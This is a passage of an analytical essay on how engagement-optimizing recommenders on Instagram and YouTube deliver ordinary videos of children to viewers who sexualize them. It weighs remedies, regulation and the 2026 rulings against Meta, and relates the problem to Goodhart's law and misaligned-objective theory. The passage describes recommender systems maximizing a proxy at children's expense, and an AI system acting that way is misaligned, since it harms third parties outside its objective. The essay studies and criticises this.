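Harmless adults lose little from this rule. Its effect on dangerous adults depends on how many of them the platform can identify, and the feedback loop makes that effect smaller than one might expect. In the earlier example, a video gets 1,000 showings a round, and its sexualizing audience starts with 1% of them and engages 12 times as often as everyone else. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of the sexualizing audience and 1% of other viewers, and the blocked showings go to other people in the same proportions.

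| Showings to the sexualizing audience | No filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 2 |
| After one round | 108 | 24 |
| After two rounds | 593 | 227 |
| After three rounds | 946 | 779 |
| **Total** | **1,657** | **1,032** |

The filter blocks 80% of the audience but prevents only 38% of the showings, because the recommender finds viewers the filter missed. The filter delays the loop by less than one round. If the sexualizing audience engaged only twice as often as others, the loop would grow slowly and the filter would prevent almost 80% of the showings. The calculation assumes the recommender can find enough unflagged viewers, which gets harder as the filter improves.

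Meta has not published figures on how its rule has worked. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier system meant to keep the same kind of adult away from the same kind of account.

### The decision about subscriptions

In 2023 Meta began broadly rolling out a tool that lets people charge a monthly fee for exclusive posts. Two of its safety teams then found hundreds of accounts, run by parents, that used the tool to sell pictures and videos of their children, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. The material was not illegal, but the subscribers were overwhelmingly men, and many were open about their sexual interest in the children. The teams found evidence that some parents knew this. Meta's reviews also found that its recommenders were promoting such accounts to users the company suspected of behaving inappropriately towards children.

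Meta could have banned these accounts from selling subscriptions. TikTok told the Journal that it bans the sale of underage modelling content, and Patreon bans underage modelling accounts. Meta's staff formally recommended the milder measure of requiring sellers of subscriptions to child-focused content to register so that the company could monitor them. People familiar with the matter said that Meta pursued neither and instead built an automated system to avoid offering the subscriptions to suspected paedophiles. The system did not always work, and people could get around it. Meta expanded subscriptions to new markets while it was still building the system.

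Meta defended the decision, saying it had launched the tools with "a robust set of safety measures" and monitored them well. It also pointed out that it took no commission on subscriptions and so had no financial incentive to encourage them, although it did take a commission on "gifts", which are tips for creators.

Later in 2024 Meta stopped letting accounts that mainly feature children offer subscriptions or receive gifts. To enforce that ban, the company only has to recognise which accounts mainly feature children, whereas the automated block required it to judge every potential buyer, including people who had never done anything on the platform to reveal a sexual interest in children. The case is only a rough guide to recommendations, because it involved payments and the Journal's report gives no failure rate for the block. It does suggest that a rule based on suspicion scores needs a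 simpler measure alongside it to deal with the people it misses.

### Leaving flagged accounts out of the training data

Withholding videos from flagged accounts does not undo what the recommender has already learned from those accounts. If it has linked two home videos because flagged accounts watched both, the link remains, and the recommender can use it to suggest the videos to viewers the platform has not flagged. A platform could break such links by removing the flagged accounts' behaviour from the training data. Platforms already do something similar when they discount views from bots.

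In one version of the earlier invented example, home videos A (100 viewers) and B (80 viewers) share only ten viewers, all from the sexualizing audience, and have a similarity of 0.11. If the platform has flagged eight of the ten and leaves them out, the calculation becomes

similarity(A, B) = 2 / √(92 × 72) = 0.02

B now ranks below the clip from the local football club, so the recommender is now unlikely to suggest B to A's viewers, including the two the platform missed.

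Wrong flags do little damage here. If two dance school videos have 500 viewers each and share 250 of them, their similarity is 0.5. If the platform wrongly flags 20% of these viewers and leaves them out, each video has 400 viewers and they share 200. The similarity is still 0.5 because the flags fell evenly on people who watched one video and people who watched both. For A and B, by contrast, the flags were concentrated among people who had watched both.

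The proposal's main advantage is that nobody loses an account or a follower when the platform makes a mistake. Recommendations would become slightly less accurate for people whose tastes resemble those of flagged accounts. To limit this, the platform could exclude from training only the flagged accounts' activity on videos of children, and keep learning from their interest in football or cooking.

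There are some technical difficulties:

- Many systems also use a person's history when they choose that person's next video. A flagged viewer who has watched 40 home videos will still get more of them unless the platform removes those videos from the history as well, or filters the results.
- A model that predicts shared audiences from images may already have learned what the sexualizing audience prefers. The platform would have to retrain it on the reduced data.
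- If the platform has flagged only one of the ten shared viewers, the similarity between A and B falls only from 0.11 to 0.10. The method depends on detecting people who watch but never contact anyone, and they are the hardest to detect.

Some evidence suggests that audience overlap can identify the right links. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory gave Meta an analysis of groups popular with people on Instagram who sexualize children. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, told the Journal that the groups "were easily ranked by overlapping membership" and that those at the top were overwhelmingly problematic. However, that evidence comes from groups formed around a topic, and people can watch a home video without joining a group. No platform has published a test of this change on ordinary videos of children.

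### Limiting how far an audience may drift

A platform could also limit a video's recommendations without judging any viewer. The first people to watch a home video are usually relatives and friends, who follow the account or have received a link. If the recommender later brings in an audience that is nothing like them, the platform could stop recommending the video or ask a person to review it.

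The embeddings that recommenders already use offer a way to measure this:

drift = 1 − cosine(u₀, uₜ)

Here u₀ is the average embedding of the first viewers and uₜ is the average embedding of the viewers the recommender has reached since. Drift is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they have nothing in common. The platform would choose the limit, perhaps after checking how much drift is normal for videos of children.

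The measure is unreliable because it averages only a handful of first viewers, and if the relatives don't use the platform, those viewers may already be strangers with a sexual interest in children. It also cannot distinguish an audience that sexualizes the child from a class of eight-year-olds in another city, so the platform would stop recommending the video in both cases. That would matter little to most families but a great deal to a young musician hoping to be discovered.

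A cruder limit would be easier to explain. The platform could, for example, let a video reach no more than five strangers for each viewer who already followed the account when the video was posted. A video that 30 relatives watch could then reach 150 strangers. The home video with 250,000 views that Kaiser and Rauchfleisch found would have needed about 42,000 followers among its viewers to get that many. A vlogger with a million followers watching could still reach five million strangers, so this limit would largely address YouTube's 2019 objection.

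The crude limit controls how many strangers see a video, not who they are. All 150 could have a sexual interest in the child if the recommender is good at finding such viewers. The limit also does little to protect children on large channels.

The platform would lose some engagement. In the experiment by Jaspal and colleagues, social connections worked only half as well as similar tastes for suggesting new videos. If that holds here, keeping a video close to its first audience could lose about half of the interest it would get from strangers. No company would accept that loss for most content, but with home videos of children, much of the lost interest would come from people the family never meant to reach.

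### Giving uploaders control

Parents can already keep videos away from strangers by making their Instagram account private, or by restricting a YouTube video to people they invite or those who have the link. A more flexible setting would leave the video public on the uploader's page but exclude it from recommendations. Grandparents could find it without an account or an invitation, while strangers would have to look for it.

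Lindsey Rowse, the owner of the dancewear shop, can restrict her ads to women, but a parent who posts a holiday video normally cannot restrict its audience that way. Many parents would not know that they needed to. A ten-year-old uploaded the Brazilian pool video, so the child would have had to make that choice.

A setting's default therefore matters more than whether the setting exists. Meta reports that 99% of people have kept on its nudity protection, which blurs suspected nude images in messages and is on by default for teenagers. When Meta warned people that a chat partner might be in another country, 1 in 10 tapped on the warning. The two features have different purposes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a notice has much less effect than a default. For adult-run accounts that feature children, Meta automatically turned on strict message settings and a comment filter,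 but for privacy it only shows account holders a notice prompting them to review their settings.

Platforms could turn recommendation off by default for any video that appears to show a child, and let parents who want a wider audience turn it on. This would have almost the same effect as a general ban on recommending such videos, but family vloggers could change the setting in a moment. It would not help a child whose parent is seeking viewers with a sexual interest in children, as some of the parents selling subscriptions were, or a child whose video a stranger has reposted, because that parent or stranger would control the setting.

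### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms accessible to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend that minors' accounts be private by default, and that recommenders give more weight to what young users say they want than to what they watch. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the Act.

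These recommendations mainly concern children who use a platform, which a six-year-old in a parent's video usually does not. The Act separately requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their recommenders pose to children's rights, and this duty is broad enough to cover such a child. But the Act leaves the choice of measures largely to the platform, so a company could comply without adopting any of the five changes above.

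The British regulator, Ofcom, has more specific rules in its codes under the Online Safety Act. Where there is a sufficient risk of grooming, Ofcom tells platforms to leave children's accounts out of the connections they suggest to users. Other measures, in force since July 2025, require platforms to keep certain harmful content out of children's feeds. In June 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms not recommend content that may be illegal until they have reviewed it. None of the three measures covers an ordinary video of a child on a parent's account, because the video is lawful and the account belongs to an adult.

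The United States has no general rule of this kind, but two cases against Meta produced specific terms in August 2026. In the first, Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites internal tests from June 2019 in which Instagram recommended similar accounts to users who followed minors' accounts, and showed those users photos of teenagers in Explore. It also quotes a Meta employee who wrote in 2020 that a feature suggesting people to connect with was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking connections between adults and minors.

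Biedscheid ordered Meta never to recommend an account belonging to someone under 18 to an adult who is not already connected to it. The order covers more people than a rule based on suspicion scores, because it also applies to dangerous adults whom Meta has not detected. Meta needs to know only each user's age, though that can be difficult too. But the order protects only accounts that belong to minors, so Instagram may still recommend a mother's public account to strangers.

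The judge refused to order any change to how the algorithms themselves work. He found the state's requests too vague to measure and compared them to putting a factory into receivership to stop its pollution. He also concluded that granting them would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Elsewhere in the judgment, he wrote that restricting one company's content recommendations but not its competitors' could threaten the company's viability.

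So the judgment treats recommending an account differently from recommending a video. The distinction makes little practical difference for an ordinary video of a child, because a stranger who is shown the video can open the account with one tap.

The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new safeguards, according to Education Week's *Judge Orders Meta to Build New Child Safeguards* (2026). The order lasts five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta said it would appeal, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expected the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

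The second case ended in a settlement with a coalition of 51 attorneys general. A federal judge in California approved it on 26 August, the day it was announced, according to Schwartz's *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal*. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and to make teenagers' accounts private by default. It will also make it harder for adults it has flagged as suspicious to find, follow or message minors, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026). Meta could previously have dropped this last practice at any time, but it is now legally required to continue it for ten years.

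AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* explains that users under 18 will also be able to choose a feed that is not personalised. This changes what a teenager sees, but does not affect who is shown a video of their younger sister. The terms that officials and news reports have described do not cover videos that adults post of children. The settlement requires an independent auditor to assess whether the safety features work. If the assessment covers the flags on suspicious adults, the auditor could check how accurate they are.

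## What the case shows about optimizing a proxy

Filters, privacy defaults and limits on how far a video spreads restrict a recommender from the outside, but its ranking model is still trained to maximize engagement. Engagement is only a proxy for what the company wants. Optimizing a proxy hard often goes wrong, usually because the proxy stops measuring what it used to measure or because people learn to manipulate it. A home video can reach people with a sexual interest in children without either of these happening.

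### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. The better-known version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a narrower definition, in which optimization itself breaks the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy, and distinguishes four ways this can happen. The examples in the table are invented.

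| Kind | What goes wrong | Example on a video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for noise | A video ranks first because its first ten viewers happened to like it |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches unusual cases, where the normal relationship no longer holds | Longer viewing usually means more enjoyment, but not at 4 a.m. |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy in a way that leaves the goal unchanged | Autoplay adds viewing time without making the videos any better |
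| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the proxy | A creator begs for comments because comments raise the ranking |

The adversarial kind does not fit an ordinary video of a child. The family isn't trying to raise its ranking, and the viewers who sexualize the child are simply watching what they like. The closest match is a subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, in which the metric depends on several things and the goal on only some of them. A simple version for this case is

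engagement = V + S

value = V − c × S

where V is ordinary interest in a video, S is sexual interest in the child, and c is the harm that comes with each unit of engagement from S. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own model, the extra cause only inflates the metric. In this one it also does damage. If V and S vary independently, then

covariance(engagement, value) = variance(V) − c × variance(S)

Across a whole platform, S accounts for hardly any of the engagement, so the covariance is positive and engagement is a reasonable guide to value. But most strangers who are shown an obscure home video scroll past it, so V is low and nearly the same for all of them, while S varies a lot. The covariance can then be negative, in which case the strangers most likely to engage are the worst ones to show the video to.

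For an ordinary video of a child that reaches viewers with a sexual interest in children, engagement was probably a bad guide to good recommendations from the first stranger's view. Optimization did not break a relationship that used to hold, so by the narrow definition this is not a Goodhart effect. For the platform as a whole, it resembles extremal Goodhart. Engagement is a useful guide on average, but ranking selects the highest predicted engagement for each video, and for some videos those predictions are for the few viewers for whom engagement is a bad guide.

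El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, and that the law is more likely to hold when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large gaps are rare but not negligible. In the formulas above, the gap is (1 + c) × S, which is zero for almost every showing on a platform and may be enormous for a few. Nobody has measured whether harm is that uneven, but if it is, the case has the kind of distribution they warn about.

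### A correct prediction counted as a success

Better prediction would make this problem worse. The model predicts that a man will watch a video of a stranger's child to the end, and he does. A more accurate model would find such viewers sooner. The advertising test on Instagram probably worked the same way, since, as Piotr Sapiezynski pointed out, low ad quality could not explain the extra men. By contrast, better prediction could reduce clickbait, the standard example of a bad engagement objective, because a platform that got better at predicting which headlines would disappoint users after they clicked would show fewer of them.

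The fault lies in what the system counts as success. In its simplest form, a recommender tries to maximize total engagement. An objective that also took account of the people in the videos would be

engagement − λ × harm to people who appear in the videos

where λ (lambda) is a price, namely the number of engagements the platform is willing to give up to avoid one unit of harm. Ranking formulas do contain negative terms, for blocks and reports, but those record the displeasure of the viewer.

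Suppose a platform has 1,000 showings of a home video to give out. Ordinary viewers would produce 50 engagements and the sexualizing audience 600. Each showing to the sexualizing audience counts as one unit of harm. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Who receives the 1,000 showings | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary viewers | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Sexualizing audience | 600 | 100 | 0 |

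The recommender's choice changes when 600 − 1,000λ falls below 50, so the penalty λ has to exceed 0.55 engagements per showing. That is a low threshold, since hardly anyone would say that sending a child's video to someone who sexualizes the child matters less than half a like. A showing in this example brings at most one engagement, so a penalty of 1 would always be enough, however keen the viewer. The recommender makes the wrong choice because the penalty is zero, and almost any serious penalty would correct it.

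The exact size of λ, the penalty per harmful showing, starts to matter when the platform has to guess which viewers pose a risk. In the earlier detector example, only 7% of flagged accounts posed a risk to children. If 1,000 showings go to flagged accounts that all engage at the same 60%, only 70 of them are harmful, and λ has to exceed 550 / 70, or about 7.9, before the platform prefers ordinary viewers. The platform then also gives up 558 engagements from harmless people, some of them grandparents. Withholding videos of children from every flagged account is equivalent to setting λ so high that no amount of engagement could outweigh it.

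Economists would call the harm to the child an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction, as pollution does. Judge Bryan Biedscheid also made the comparison with pollution in his New Mexico ruling against Meta. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026), he wrote that the platforms' harmful effects on children "do not stay contained by its platforms". He meant sexual exploitation and other harms to children generally, not family videos in particular. In this analogy, λ works like a tax on each tonne of smoke, except that an inspector can measure smoke, whereas only the platform can estimate who received a video.

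Someone also has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that there is no purely "bottom up" way to make such trade-offs, so designers must in the end choose what counts as valuable.

### What happens to values an objective leaves out

A machine can destroy something people value without having a goal that opposes it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for a simple model. A person values all L attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that covers only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

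They first prove that if the optimization reaches a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is then at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. That would improve the score, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The person's total is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A recommender that counts only revenue and quality raises both to about 7.1 and lets diversity and well-being drop to 0. Its score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the person's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

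A second theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. A large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. (The exact condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that utility is compact.) At least one missing attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The model also assumes that the machine pursues one fixed objective to the end, on behalf of one person.

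Some of this carries over to home videos. The ranking formula has no term for the child's safety, and showing a video to one viewer takes that showing away from another. The first theorem shows that a system that puts no value on the child's safety will give it up for any gain, however small. Children are therefore not protected by the fact that people with a sexual interest in them contribute so little to a platform's total engagement that the company would hardly notice losing it.

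Other conditions of the theorem don't hold in practice, because real recommenders make mistakes and explore, and many home videos stop circulating before the feedback loop has gone far. The theorem therefore shows the direction in which a platform moves, but not how far it has moved. The second theorem's unlimited loss isn't literally possible either, because the number of viewers and showings is finite, but the harm to one child can still be severe.

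The theorem's assumption of a single person is the hardest to apply here. If that person is the company, and the company wants only engagement, then the recommender's objective omits nothing the company cares about, and the recommender produces exactly what the company wants while harming the child. The theorem applies only if the utility function represents something wider, such as what the company says it wants or what society wants. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work.

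They also analyse two remedies. In the first, the machine holds the missing attributes constant while it improves the others. Limiting how far a video's audience may drift is a rough version of this, because engagement can then grow only among people similar to the first viewers. In the second, the person regularly revises the objective so that it always covers what currently matters most. This works in the model if the machine doesn't change the world too fast and the person can observe every attribute, including the missing ones. Platforms revise their formulas constantly, but they can't correct for something they don't track. Meta once compared how often Instagram recommended minors' accounts to suspicious adults and to other adults. No platform has published a similar measurement for ordinary videos of children.

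### Why asking users doesn't solve it

The usual remedy for a bad engagement objective is to optimize what users say they want instead of what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make the theoretical case. They model each user as two decision-makers. System 1 reacts impulsively to each item, while system 2 thinks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves straight on to the next. After system 2 has had enough, the user therefore watches on average

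p / (1 − p)

more items, which is four if p is 80%. A platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users will serve these people badly, even if it sincerely wants to please them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user which ones they wanted to see. The algorithm's political tweets were angrier and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, and users wanted them less. When the researchers re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets per person by what that person said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell.

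Hostility fell too, but almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets attacking their own side, while tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. Users asked for fewer attacks on themselves, but not on the people they disliked. The result is about politics and rests on a small pool of tweets, but it shows that optimizing for users' satisfaction can leave out harm to people who aren't surveyed.

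The same gap is much wider for a child in a home video. A viewer who sexualizes the child may be entirely satisfied, both on impulse and on reflection. Stray and colleagues describe an earlier method by Milli and others that treats clicks on "see less often" as the ground truth for negative value and uses them to infer the value of likes, shares and views, so it too measures only the viewer's displeasure.

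Asking users what they want to see would still help in some cases, because some people with a sexual interest in children presumably don't want to keep being shown videos that appeal to it. A recommender that followed their stated wishes would stop sending them these videos, which would also protect the children.

The platform also has to take account of people other than the viewer. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by stated preference and broke ties in favour of less hostile ones, hostility towards the other side fell sharply. Their tie-break acts like a small penalty for harm. Stray and colleagues note that recommenders affect non-users too, and that users may make choices that harm others. They describe methods for balancing the interests of several groups, but as of 2022 these methods had not been used in practice.

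In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) call the people an item is about, such as the child in a video, its "subjects". They want the people a recommender affects to help design and evaluate it, but say that deep involvement of such groups is still at an early stage. A six-year-old can't take part in a design workshop, but parents could, as could adults whose parents posted videos of them years ago. Parents who earn money from their children's videos would be poor representatives, because they too may benefit from the audience.

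### The same proxy inside the company

Companies set goals for staff as well as for software. According to Fox Business, documents that The Wall Street Journal reviewed in 2023 show that Meta broadly barred its safety staff from making changes that might reduce daily active users "by any measurable amount". Such a rule excludes any safety change that would measurably reduce daily users, however much harm the change would prevent.

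How strict that is depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose a platform tests a change on 10 million users against 10 million others, and 60% of users normally open the app on a given day. It could detect a drop of about 0.04 percentage points, which is a little over 400,000 people on a platform with a billion users. A change that cut the rate from 60% to 57% for 1% of users would lower the overall rate by only 0.03 points and pass undetected, while one that cut it from 60% to 59.9% for everyone would be detected and fail.

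So the rule, read literally, permits harsh measures against a small group but forbids mild ones that affect everybody. Current and former employees told the Journal that Meta needed the second kind, because to stop the system from pushing harmful content to people interested in it, the company would have to significantly change the same algorithms that drive engagement for normal users.

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who worked on safety at Meta, described similar incentives when he testified for several US states in August 2026. He said that performance reviews and pay for people working on user-facing products depended mostly on user numbers and time spent, and that "in that context, safety was an afterthought" (Associated Press, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Béjar last worked there in 2021, so he has no firsthand knowledge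 of more recent practice.

User numbers are a means to revenue, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows what can happen when an objective rewards a means for its own sake. In its example, an agent earns a large reward for reaching a goal by way of an intermediate state. If the objective also gives a twentieth of that reward for each step spent in the intermediate state, the best policy is to stay there, because reaching the goal means a very long wait before the next chance. Unlike this agent, a company has managers who can notice that a target has stopped making sense, but the example does show that a small mistake in an objective can have a large effect on behaviour.

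Meta disputes this account. Its vice president Samantha Stetson told the Journal that the company's systems are effective at reducing harmful content and that it had invested billions in safety. A spokesman said a task force had expanded automated detection of suspicious users and was removing tens of thousands of accounts a month. Neither reply, as the Journal reported it, addressed the rule about daily users. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that Meta argued at trial that it had not interfered with any public right comparable to clean air or water, and that young people in the state also use other platforms. After the ruling, the company said it was confident in its record of protecting teenagers.

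Some of Meta's later decisions suggest that the rule was never absolute or has since weakened. The company stopped accounts that mainly feature children from selling subscriptions, and it has agreed to make teenagers' accounts private by default, which could well reduce use. Removing tens of thousands of accounts a month is weaker evidence, because a loss of that size would be too small to notice in the daily count.

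Courts have now given Meta some financial reasons to account for harm, but only for what the settlement terms define as harm. Béjar called the August settlement with the states a "significant milestone" but objected that "it allows Meta to define harm" (Fortune's *You only get like two hours of alcohol* (2026)). If the company's definition covers only teenagers who use its apps, it leaves out a small child in a parent's video.

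### Other explanations

Failed moderation explains much of what the Journal and Maldita.es found, but not the Brazilian pool video or the jewellery ads, which would have passed a perfect check. Some people would blame moderation rather than the recommender's objective. If they were right, the harm should fall roughly in step with improvements in detection, and a platform that removed every rule-breaking video would have little left to fix.

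Others emphasize demand. In their view, people with a sexual interest in children look for videos of children, and the recommender only saves them time. If so, switching off recommendations should barely change how much these viewers watch or which children they find. The studies of political videos make the first prediction plausible, but the second is hard to believe for a home video with four views. The demand explanation is also compatible with the one about objectives, because an engagement objective measures demand.

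A third possibility is that the recommender did what its owner wanted and the real decision was commercial. If so, the company could reduce the harm with methods it already has, and would do so once inaction became expensive. Meta's response to advertisers fits this explanation well. The Journal's test results alone had not led Meta to fix the feeds, but after the Journal contacted brands whose ads had appeared in them, several said Meta had told them it was investigating and would pay for outside audits. Match Group, which owns Tinder, had already begun cancelling advertising and later halted all its ads on Reels.

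The audits were to measure how often ads appear beside content Meta considers unacceptable. Meta could lower that figure by moving the ads, and the same viewers would still receive the videos of children.

If the engagement objective is the main cause, the problem should appear wherever a platform ranks by predicted engagement, even if its managers mean well and don't know about it, and it should grow as predictions improve. Its presence on both YouTube and Instagram, which different companies built, gives this explanation some support. But both platforms depend on advertising, so we can't tell from them whether the main cause is the objective or the business that chose it. If it is the objective, a non-profit platform with the same ranking formula should produce the same matches between videos and viewers. If it is the commercial motive, the non-profit's managers should stop those matches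 soon after finding out.

The engagement objective probably best explains how the matches begin, because nobody had to choose them. It explains much less about why Instagram's feeds stayed the same after August 2023. By then, people at Meta had the test results and could have changed what the recommender counted as a success.
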